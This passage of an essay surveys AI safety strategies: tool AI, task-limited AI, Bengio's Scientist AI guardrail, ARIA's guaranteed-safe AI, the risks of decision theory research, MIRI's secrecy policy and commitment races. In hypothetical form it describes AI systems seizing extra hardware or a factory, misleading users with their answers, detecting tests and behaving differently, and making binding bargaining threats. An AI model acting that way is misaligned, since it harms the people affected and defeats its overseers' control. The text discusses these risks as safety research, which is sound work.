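Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool, not confining an AI whose goals would favour escape. A tool might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong plan first, but nothing in its instructions would favour a misleading report. Its users could examine the predictions, change the request and run the tool again. He also thought a general-purpose tool might advance Friendliness theory so much that all earlier work on the subject would become obsolete.

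In the 2011 emails with Tallinn that GiveWell published, Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a short program. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

| Line | What it does |
|---|---|
| `utility = construct_utility(user_input)` | Turns the user's request into a rule for scoring outcomes |
| `for each action in all_possible_actions:` | Repeats the next three lines for every action on a fixed list |
| `outcome = prediction_function(action, data)` | Predicts what would happen if someone took the action |
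| `score = utility(outcome)` | Scores the predicted outcome |
| `if score > best_score: keep this action` | Replaces the current leader if the new action scores higher |
| `report(best_action)` | Displays the winner, broken into parts, with predictions for different times |

Suppose a hospital manager asks a program for the cheapest way to halve a waiting list. The program compares plans costing £5 million, £4 million and £1 million, and displays the £1 million plan. The manager sees that it works by striking patients off the list, adds a rule against that, and runs the program again. An agent that executed the plan instead of reporting it would already have started striking off patients.

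Karnofsky thought that only `prediction_function` needed to do anything beyond the abilities of people and computers at the time. He asked Tallinn which line worried him, and Tallinn chose the same one. To answer a hard question, such as whether a given program will ever halt, the predictor would need powerful internal processes. Tallinn wanted to know what would stop those processes from doing damage while they ran, for instance by taking over more hardware.

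Tallinn also pointed out that anyone could connect the tool to a simple "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries it out. In his example, the program uses the tool to find out which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this loop would probably create a powerful agent, but he was more worried about a greedy owner who used the tool's reports to develop superweapons. Karnofsky thought the remedy was security, because such an owner would also ignore Friendliness theory. This is a fair point against the Institute's research, but it also implies that a tool is safe only if careful people control it.

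Other critics told Karnofsky that a tool would turn into an agent once it improved its own code or gathered its own data. Karnofsky replied that programmers could let it improve itself for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool. He added that the tool could recommend what data to collect, and that people could let it do the simpler kinds of collection itself once experience showed they didn't need to check it.

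### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) objected that the short program left unexplained how it understands what the user wants, models the world, finds good plans, and explains them.

The second line of the program tries every possible action, which is impractical for most real problems. Even Google Maps needs shortcuts to choose a route. Yudkowsky gave the Rubik's Cube as an example of a harder search. Anyone can check a solution by turning the faces, but it took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. The people who did this had to invent new algorithms. A planner that outdid them would have to do original computer science and write its own code, which is far more than running a human-like "prediction function" on faster hardware.

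A powerful search also makes errors in the prediction step more dangerous. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous but scores higher than any good plan because of a flaw in the predictor. A program that examines 1,000 random plans has about a 0.1% chance of recommending such a plan. A program that examines ten million will almost certainly find one and rank it first. The user can still reject it, but only if the report reveals what is wrong.

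That makes the last line of the program important, and Yudkowsky thought it was also a hard problem. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends moving a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check whether the protein will fold as predicted.

Designers might therefore score plans partly on how well the user understands them, but then the program has to choose its words for their effect on the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide in despair. The forecast was accurate, and the suicide got rid of the disease at no cost. If the program were scored on good outcomes instead, it might tell the user something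 false that leads to an outcome it rates highly.

Karnofsky answered in the comments with a more careful procedure. His test case was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. A program would compute AIXI's best plan, print it, and answer questions about the plan's effects. It would print and answer by following fixed rules, without pursuing a goal. People would adjust the request until the plan looked safe and then carry it out by other means.

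The fixed rules deal with the patient example, because the program no longer picks its words for their effect. But Yudkowsky doubted that the rules could produce a useful explanation. AIXI models the world with the same vast collection of programs as Solomonoff induction, and nobody would know which part of them stood for a person or a house. Even with a clearer model, the program would need a way to choose which effects to mention. One plan for getting a grandmother out of a burning house might destroy her music collection while another saved it. Because a complete list of effects would never end, the program would have to be selective, and choosing to mention the music requires information about what she cares about.

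Karnofsky replied that engineers had repeatedly dealt with such difficulties. Nobody could follow the raw calculations in Google Maps, but the map lets a driver check the route. Yudkowsky countered that the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms and made recommendations that were very hard to explain. Karnofsky suspected that the engineers had good ways of understanding the system, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had looked into it.

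Karnofsky's argument is strongest where checking a plan is much easier than devising it, as with a route or a mathematical proof. It is weaker for a plan to reform an economy, whose effects are too many and too slow for anyone to check in advance. Yudkowsky showed that most of the hard problems remain when the instruction to act is removed, but he did not show that a tool is as dangerous as an agent. He accepted that designing an AI that does not modify itself would remove one part of the work, and mainly argued that building it safely would take the same kind of specialist.

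Modern language models do not fit Karnofsky's program well, because they have no separate line that scores outcomes. But Tallinn's warning about the master program has proved accurate. Developers have strong commercial reasons to turn models that answer questions into agents, and they routinely do so by running a model in a loop and letting it use other software.

### Task-limited AI

In the GiveWell emails, Tallinn also suggested limits for an AI that does act. He said a safe optimiser, and each of its parts, should seek a good enough result instead of the best possible one, and should have limited contact with the rest of the world. Designers of task-limited AI take this approach by building it for one bounded job and limiting what it thinks about and how far it can change itself.

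Giving an AI a bounded job does not by itself limit what it will do to complete the job. Suppose an AI has to make 1,000 doses of a vaccine. An ordinary plan has a 99% chance of success, and taking over a second factory would raise that to 99.9%. An AI that maximises its chance of success will take over the factory. An AI that accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance can stop at the ordinary one, but it might consider the takeover first and accept that instead. So the designers also have to restrict which plans the AI considers, perhaps to those that use the equipment in one laboratory, and make sure it cannot rewrite the restriction.

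*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to limit an AI: narrow knowledge, a small range of possible actions, and a short planning horizon. An AI that knows only protein chemistry is badly equipped to deceive its operators. One that plans only an hour ahead gains nothing from a scheme that would take a month to succeed. However, these two limits also prevent an AI from doing work that needs broad knowledge or long-term planning.

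Tallinn thought the same two options applied to Karnofsky's tool: it was either a narrow AI, safe only because it fell well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people, or a general predictor that seemed safe only because people asked it narrow questions. Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that human prediction came from millions of years of trial and error, so even a very capable system might have no quick way to improve on it. He noted that people are much cleverer than insects but still cannot predict exactly what an insect will do. His reply does not help much if the tool's safety depends on it being poor at programming, because AI systems now write software very well.

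### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to limit an AI's goals and agency while keeping its knowledge as broad as possible. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI. An overview on LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into the ability to act on the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. LawZero wants to restrict the first two and increase the third.

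As Bengio and colleagues described it in February 2025, Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference system uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. The estimates should be calibrated, so that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. The system also keeps more than one theory in play. Say an AI agent in a laboratory proposes an experiment. One theory, which is 90% likely to be right, puts the chance of a dangerous leak at 0.1%. A rival theory, which is 10% likely, puts it at 30%. Going by the likelier theory, the risk is 0.1%, but averaging over both gives:

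*0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.09%*

Scientist AI could then act as a guardrail and block the experiment. In the version that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system goes ahead, *p*, with the probability if it holds back, *p*₀. It blocks the action when

*log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α*

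where α is a threshold that people choose. If the chance of a leak without the experiment is 0.1%, going ahead multiplies the odds by about 32. A threshold that allowed at most a tenfold increase would stop it.

Two rules are meant to keep the predictor from picking up goals during training. The first is that most text enters the training data as a record that a certain person made a certain claim at a certain time. Only items such as direct measurements, completed computations and proved statements enter as facts. The predictor then has to explain why a drug company called its product harmless, and training doesn't push it to repeat the claim or imitate the company. The second rule is that training never depends on the effects of the predictor's answers. Chatbots, by contrast, learn partly from whether people approve of their answers, which can teach them to flatter.

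The 2025 proposal also addresses the example of the patient. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the AI what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist or its answers have no effect. A forecast about that world cannot be self-fulfilling. But people in the real world will act on the forecast, so it may be a poor guide to what happens next.

In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues proved that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The guardrail would let serious harm through only if the predictor underestimated the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are extremely rare among those training could produce, and that nothing in the training makes them more likely. If a disaster required 20 independent errors, each with a 10% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰.

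That multiplication is invalid if the errors have a common cause. For instance, if the data contain no sign of some hazard, every answer about it may be wrong in the same direction. The proof guarantees safety only relative to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the data. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, and agents that people build around the predictor. Their whole argument also depends on sorting claims from facts, and they list what that step must achieve but give no finished method for it.

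LawZero's funding has grown much faster than its experimental results. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that LawZero started with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 it had about 40 staff and hoped to reach 100 within a year. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail for other companies' models.

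LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind its proof. The experiment on its research page used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to detect when it is in training, which would matter for safety. But the experiment does not measure how many harmful actions a Scientist AI would catch or how many harmless ones it would block by mistake.

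### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio also worked with David Dalrymple and others on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes a mathematical guarantee of an AI's behaviour with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is correct.

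For example, an AI might run a pump to fill a 100-litre tank. In the world model, the level rises only when the pump is on, by at most 5 litres a minute. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. Once a minute the AI decides whether to run the pump, and a fixed rule keeps it off whenever the tank holds 90 litres or more. If the level is below 90, it can't pass 95 in the next minute, and if it is 90 or more, it can't rise. A tank that starts at 95 litres or less will therefore never go above 95. This proof covers every possible sequence of decisions, including those made by a neural network that nobody understands, whereas testing could cover only some of them.

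Real systems need much longer proofs, but checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. An untrusted AI can therefore search for the proof, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann extends the idea to uncertain settings, where a specification might set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

ARIA, a British government research agency, is funding the largest test of the approach. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In early 2024, Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical fields. He wanted this demonstration to build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that check its outputs.

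Rapid AI progress then led ARIA to change the plan. ARIA had been about to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) quotes Dalrymple as expecting ordinary models to gain many of the same skills soon anyway. He thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough, and ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to proof-writing tools. Ammann, who succeeded him, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems, explaining that fast progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

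By mid-2026 the programme's applied results were mostly preparatory. One team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. Dalrymple has suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. The best evidence that one can work comes from HACMS, an American military research programme that showed about a decade ago that formal proofs can make software meaningfully more secure. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it would not limit the behaviour of a powerful general-purpose AI.

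Rapid progress has therefore made the political half of the plan harder and the technical half easier. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics program without help, a task estimated to take human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. Systems that can do this are likely to make formal proofs much less work to produce. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so its tools may still arrive in time to be useful, though probably not as a check that every powerful AI must pass.

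ARIA also funds a good deal of theory. Researchers in one part of the programme are looking for a common mathematical language for systems that mix software, physical processes and chance, using category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. This work is foundational, but it is meant to describe particular machines and their surroundings, whereas MIRI wanted an account of ideal reasoning.

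### Why start with limits

Much of this work fits the way people already build AI. A company could add a guardrail to a model it already sells, and proof tools can check ordinary software whether a person or an AI wrote it. This is why constrained design had a better chance than theory of fitting the way AI is built in the illustrative comparison of programmes. Design also had a better chance of maturing in time, but ARIA's well-funded programme had to abandon part of its plan within two years, which is a reason for caution about that estimate.

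Limited systems also produce feedback early. In the exchange with Yudkowsky, Karnofsky argued that building a tool, examining its output and adjusting it was faster and safer than trying to prove a design safe before running it. One commenter answered that cryptographers and the engineers of the space shuttle's software relied on careful proof or checking before use, because failure would be so damaging. Another pointed out that even a proven encryption scheme can fail, for example because a real processor gives off heat and radio waves that reveal the secret key. A sensible developer would want both methods. But testing will miss some failures, and Bengio and colleagues point to evidence that AI systems are learning to detect tests and behave differently during them.

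Finally, the limits could be enough if they keep moderately capable systems safe while people use those systems to prepare for stronger ones, even if they would fail on a superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues list helping to build smarter AI safely as one of three uses for Scientist AI, and Carl Shulman has proposed having limited AIs do safety research. Related research looks for ways to supervise AI systems that may already have harmful goals.

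All these designs depend on somebody's description of the world or of what counts as harm, and this is their main weakness. Suppose the tank has a faulty valve that lets in one litre a minute even when the pump is off. A tank at 95 litres will start to overflow after five minutes. The proof is still valid, and the verifier will still accept it, because the world model doesn't include the valve.

| Design | What its designers limit | An error that could defeat it |
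|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Carrying out plans | The report leaves out a harmful side effect |
| Task-limited AI | Scope, planning and self-modification | Permitted actions combine to do harm that nobody foresaw |
| Scientist AI | Goals and agency | The data contain no sign of the hazard, so the guardrail rates it as unlikely |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Behaviour outside a specification | The world model or the specification omits a way of doing harm |

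Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people have to place more trust in the specifications and assumptions. Her programme is therefore developing ways for people to find hidden assumptions and edge cases, and monitors that compare the world model with what actually happens. A monitor would detect the water rising while the pump was off, but it could not help with a disaster that happened too fast for anyone to respond. Specifications may be harder to repair than world models. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally state the difference between right and wrong conduct without listing every case, and compare the task to writing a law with no loopholes.

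How much this matters depends on how capable the AI is. A weak system may never encounter a gap in its specification, and if it does, its operators can usually switch it off and fix the mistake. A very capable system that searches through millions of plans is much more likely to find the gap, and may leave no time to fix it. The case for starting with limits is therefore strongest if AI systems stay moderately capable for long enough to be useful.

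Even an agent with a perfect decision theory needs a goal and a model of the world, and either could be wrong, so the same weakness is not automatically an argument for theory. But it does make some theoretical questions more urgent than others. For example, MIRI's diamond-making AI needs a goal that keeps its meaning when the AI's model of physics changes. Anyone who writes a safety specification in terms of one world model faces the same problem when they have to replace that model with a better one.

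## The case that decision theory research can raise the risk

People who worry that theoretical work will bring unsafe AI sooner usually want differential progress, which means advancing protective knowledge faster than dangerous knowledge. Wei Dai, who had independently arrived at some of the ideas behind logical decision theory, came to doubt that decision theory counted as protective.

Dai gave his reasons in an online discussion of the report from a workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit. The participants had compared AI designed from scratch with whole brain emulation, which runs a detailed computer model of a particular human brain. They put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if designed AI came first. Even so, they advised against speeding up emulation, mainly because the research would probably bring superintelligent machines sooner. Dai asked whether the same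 argument applied to designed AI. Luke Muehlhauser agreed that it did, but the Singularity Institute still wanted faster progress on some AI topics, including decision theory.

By then Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, because it seemed to help unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. He thought some kinds of AI might not work at all until somebody got their decision theory "right enough". He expected AIXI, for example, to fail because of its flawed decision theory, and the people trying to make it practical did not seem to have noticed the flaw. Dai also thought so few people were working on decision theory for AI that their choices could matter a good deal. Within Friendly AI research, he saw only ethics and metaphilosophy as safe topics.

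### When helpful work does net harm

Dai believed that even a complete decision theory would leave many other problems unsolved, so the chance of success would remain tiny unless emulation or enhanced human intelligence came first. Work on decision theory would therefore be counterproductive if it raised the chance of unsafe AI arriving first "by even a small delta".

Let *q* be the chance that AI comes before emulation. Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if AI comes first, and *b* the chance if emulation does. Without the work, the overall chance of a good outcome is

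*qa + (1 − q)b*

Suppose the work raises *a* by ε because the theory helps make AI safe, and raises *q* by δ because it also helps people build AI sooner. The overall chance becomes

*(q + δ)(a + ε) + (1 − q − δ)b*

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the effect of the work:

*qε − δ(b − a − ε)*

The term *q*ε is the benefit in cases where AI would have come first anyway. The other term is the loss in cases where the work lets AI overtake emulation. The work therefore does net harm when

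*δ(b − a − ε) > qε*

The workshop's estimate gives *a* = 0.14. For illustration, let *q* = 0.8, *b* = 0.5 and ε = 0.001. The benefit is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, and *b* − *a* − ε is 0.359, so the harm equals the benefit when δ is 0.0008 / 0.359, or about 0.0022. With these values, the work does more harm than good if it raises the chance of AI coming first from 80% to above about 80.22%.

| Change to the illustrative figures | Break-even δ |
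|---|---|
| None | 0.0022 |
| The work also raises *b* by 0.001 | 0.0028 |
| The work raises *a* by 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 0.023 |
| *b* is 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 0.014 |
| *b* is 0.15 instead of 0.5 | 0.089 |
| *b* is 0.14, the same as *a* | The work does no net harm at any δ |

The break-even figure is tiny mainly because ε is tiny. With the original figures, δ has to be a little more than twice ε before the work does harm. So even if decision theory speeds up AI slightly, Dai's conclusion holds only if the theory does very little for safety and emulation is a much safer route.

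Another participant disputed the last of these assumptions. Emulated researchers might do thousands of years of thinking about safety, compared with perhaps 50 to 80 years before emulation arrived. But people building unsafe AI would have emulations too, so the race would continue at a higher speed. On this view, delay alone does not lower the eventual risk, because a catastrophe can still follow it. A working friendly AI would remove the danger permanently, so a small chance of building one could justify some extra risk now. In the formula, this means that *b* is not much higher than *a*. When *b* is 0.15, the break-even δ is forty times as large as when it is 0.5.

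Dai replied that friendly AI is so much harder to build than unfriendly AI that its developers would need a large lead in researchers and computing power to win the race before brain emulation arrives. After emulation, he argued, the race would be fairer and a small lead might be enough. Whoever dominated emulation would also have little reason to rush to build a superintelligence. His critic thought they might rush anyway out of stupidity, and wanted enough theory in place beforehand to make waiting respectable.

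Developers have since built powerful AI by training large neural networks, while no one has emulated a human brain. Emulation still has supporters. The announcement of the Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* said that forecasts that advanced AI would come sooner had led some people to ask whether they could speed up emulation enough for it to arrive first. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI, that they are not obviously more trustworthy, and that the technology would need a global AI moratorium to mature. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* adds that a project which solved between 5% and 95% of the problems would mostly help AI developers, since extracting useful abilities from the brain is much easier than copying a whole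 person.

All this pushes *q* towards 1, which weakens Dai's argument, because δ can never be larger than 1 − *q*. If *a*, *b* and ε keep their illustrative values, then once *q* passes about 0.997, δ can't be large enough to do net harm. The argument can still hold if *b* stands for another slow but safer route, such as enhancing human intelligence, which Dai also mentioned, or an international agreement to delay. It would still need evidence that decision theory makes AI arrive sooner.

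### Comparing the two speeds

In a 2013 comment on Dai's *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame*, Paul Christiano suggested a test that does not depend on emulation. It compares how much a project speeds up the start of serious safety work with how much it speeds up the arrival of AI. He would tentatively favour a project that sped up safety work twice as much as AI, and would call ten times as much a clear win. He had earlier thought 1.1 times was enough, but raised the cutoff because of a very short discussion with Carl Shulman.

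It may seem odd that any ratio above 1 is not enough. Suppose a project brings AI forward by one year and serious safety work by two. Safety researchers gain a year, but everyone else loses a year in which they might have prepared in other ways, for example by building better institutions. Say a year of serious safety work is worth *w*, a year of other preparation is worth *v*, and *r* is the ratio of the two speed-ups. The project does good when

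*(r − 1)w > v, or r > 1 + v/w*

A cutoff of 1.1 then implies that a year of other preparation is worth a tenth as much as a year of safety work, and a cutoff of 2 implies that the two are worth the same.

Christiano thought Dai would reject such a project at any ratio, but Dai said this was not his argument. He feared that some developers would deploy each new AI ability without waiting for anyone to make it safe, either because they cared mostly about the near future or because they thought their values were simple enough to pass on to a machine. Safety researchers could not get far ahead of these developers, because much of the work depends on the design of the particular AI. Because AIs are easy to copy, even a short delay could cost careful developers most of the world's new wealth. An earlier start on safety is then worth much less than one would expect from the ratio.

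Dai also told MIRI's supporters that its research was shortening the time until advanced AI. A commenter doubted this because work on self-reference seemed more useful for keeping an AI's goals stable than for making it intelligent. Later events support the commenter's view. According to MIRI's *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018), machine learning researchers were not using logical induction or functional decision theory, and MIRI had not expected them to. Developers of later large language models did not need them either.

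So δ was probably very small for the decision theory that MIRI published, but the same evidence lowers ε. A theory that AI developers ignore does not make their systems more capable, and it does not make them safer either, unless it helps indirectly through the people who study it.

### Keeping results private

MIRI was concerned enough about the danger of speeding up AI that in 2018 it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

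MIRI explained the danger by comparing two pieces of mathematics, interval arithmetic and probability theory. Ordinary computer arithmetic stores rounded numbers, so small errors can build up. Interval arithmetic instead keeps a lower and an upper bound. For example, if a number lies between 4 and 4.41, its square root lies between 2 and 2.1. This tells programmers how large the error can be but does not make a computer faster, and MIRI thought that if its discoveries were like this, it should publish them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability, but the theory was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI thought its work might turn out like either example, and that nobody could tell in advance which ideas an insight would lead to five or ten years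 later.

MIRI had reasons for its policy of keeping research private besides the fear of helping AI developers. It thought its early results were of little use to outsiders, and compared them to the physicist Michael Faraday's journals, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed the ideas into equations. Explaining such results took time away from research. Some staff had also been holding back from ideas because they did not yet know whether it was safe to share them. They reported thinking more freely at private retreats. The policy let them explore an idea first and check its dangers before sharing it.

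Secrecy is meant to reduce δ in the inequality without giving up ε. But a theory can only make AI safer if the people who build AI eventually use it, so MIRI would have to publish in the end. The longer it waited, the less time others would have to build on the work. MIRI also expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money and get outside criticism. Dai had considered working in secret years earlier and was sceptical, because secrets are very hard to keep and secrecy gives up part of the benefit.

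MIRI said that leaks would matter less if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because its theory would have little time to influence capabilities research. It did not want a policy that was safe only in that case, and the uncertainty in 2018 was a fair reason for caution. AI then advanced through deep learning, so the policy probably prevented little harm, and MIRI lived with its drawbacks until it changed its strategy.

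### Wrong answers held with confidence

Secrecy also worsens the danger that researchers will get wrong answers to philosophical problems and think they are right. In 2013 Dai told Yudkowsky that he was worried about MIRI doing this, not about it failing to solve its philosophical problems and wasting its donors' money.

Dai was answering a remark by Shulman, who expected a small team building a friendly AI to demand a very high standard of proof and to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai doubted that the team could meet this standard. Any design rests on many philosophical assumptions, and a superintelligence might make some of them permanent. Yet philosophers have fully settled almost none of the important problems in their field. Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction both looked very good until people found problems their inventors had missed. If a design depends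 on ten independent assumptions and the team is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%.

Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusion. He also thought the record of academic philosophers was weak evidence about his own chances, because they worked so differently from him. Dai pointed out that the answer to whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, fits in a single bit but is still hard to find. He had also written posts about what he saw as holes in Yudkowsky's views on metaethics, utilitarianism and personal identity.

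Another commenter objected that philosophy's record looks bad because people reclassify its solved problems as science. Dai answered that people could check solutions to most of those problems by proof or experiment, which did not seem to be true of the problems in designing a friendly AI.

Christiano questioned whether anyone had to solve these problems first. Developers could aim for an AI that leaves people in control, or one that pursues what people would want after thinking for longer. There are usually many ways to reach a goal, and he saw no strong reason to think that all of them required a finished decision theory. Dai replied that "in control" and "thinking for longer" are hard to define for a machine that influences what people choose.

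Teams make philosophical assumptions with or without a theory, so the added danger comes from the confidence a theory gives them. Soares imagined a careful team stuck with a system it knew to be unsafe. A convincing but mistaken theory could lead even that team to go ahead. Outside critics are most likely to find the mistake in time, and a team that keeps its results private hears from fewer of them.

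This has not happened so far, because developers have not built powerful AI around a theory of this kind. Dai's point is a much stronger reason to use foundational theory carefully than to stop studying it. Researchers found the flaws in earlier theories by criticizing them, and would have kept those mistakes if they had stopped.

### Commitment races

Better decision theory might also make AIs more dangerous to one another. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes a contest in which each bargaining agent gains by committing before the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

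Suppose two AIs have to divide ten units of energy and will get nothing if they fight. If one has irrevocably committed to taking nine, the other does best by accepting one, so each would like to commit first. If both commit to nine before learning about each other, they will fight.

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies and cowards, since they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and give in to any credible threat. Such agents would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing before the others. An AI might therefore bind itself while it still understands very little. AIs may also be able to make commitments that humans cannot, by changing their own code.

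Some logical decision theories are updateless, which means that an agent using them follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts, even if another choice looks better afterwards. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. The pressure to commit early is greatest in acausal bargaining, where agents that may never meet make deals by predicting or simulating one another, because other agents could respond to a commitment as soon as they predicted it. Kokotajlo is not certain that such bargaining will ever happen.

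Disaster can happen even when both sides have good intentions. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than one's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

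For example, suppose two AIs are dividing ten units of energy. A can use all ten, but B can use only five. The Nash solution gives them five each, because 5 × 5 = 25 is the largest possible product. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A 6⅔ and B 3⅓, which is two-thirds of each one's maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand 11⅔ units in total, more than the ten available. Each counts the other's demand as unfair and has committed to punishing it.

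Yudkowsky thought a sensible agent could make such commitments pointless. Suppose two players are splitting $10, and one demands $6 or nothing. If the agent considers $5 each fair, it would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so the other player gains nothing by making it, however early it commits. This policy also makes honest disagreements about fairness less likely to end without a deal. In the energy example, B thinks A deserves five units, so it would accept A's demand for 6⅔ with a probability just under 75%. The two would then fail to agree about a quarter of the time instead of always.

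Dai was less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to be stuck in the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky agreed he could not resolve the underlying difficulty and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

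In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni explains why updatelessness does not guarantee compatible demands. An updateless agent can make commitments that vary with circumstances, such as "accept half unless the other side needs more". But it still has an incentive to limit how far its decision depends on the other agent's, because an agent that always adjusts is easy to exploit. If both sides reason this way, they may again make incompatible demands. Yudkowsky's policy makes an unfair demand unprofitable, but it cannot undo one that the other side has already committed to. DiGiovanni nevertheless expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict.

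The problem of commitment races is hard to dismiss. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that superintelligent AIs should make their commitments before simulating each other and punish excessive demands only mildly. If each side demanded 51% of a pie, each would get 47%, so slightly incompatible demands would cause only a small loss. Within days, the author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent following this plan would do better by adding an exception to give in to anyone who had made an unbreakable demand without knowing about the exception. But if agents add it, making unbreakable demands becomes advantageous again.

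Commitment races are a weak reason to stop decision theory research, because agents that follow the standard theories are among the most likely to get caught in them. Kokotajlo worried that developers would build an AI around causal or evidential decision theory, or that an immature AI would pick up that style of reasoning by itself. An AI that needs a better theory would not be safer if researchers had never looked for one. The research could do harm if AIs learned from it to make binding commitments before anyone understood how they should bargain.

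Today's AI systems show little sign of heading that way. Their developers train them on human writing and do not install a decision theory. Developers can also usually retrain a model that behaves badly, which makes it hard for the model to make permanent commitments. Kokotajlo has noted that real agents seldom start out as pure consequentialists and usually have learned or evolved defences against exploitation. He still treats the problem as one of his top priorities, because human bargaining habits might fail in situations unlike anything in human history.

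### Safety measures that make the fall worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, extend the worry about harm to safety work in general. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. They think AI safety may work in the same way. Their argument has four premises:

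1. An AI safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting an event as a failure if it directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle and discuss three kinds of reply.

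An optimist denies that failure is certain, because safety measures might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that preventing harm takes precision that causing it does not. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, chance fluctuations would eventually leave safety behind. Others hope to limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues reply that this depends on the same fallible people, and that some losses are irreversible.

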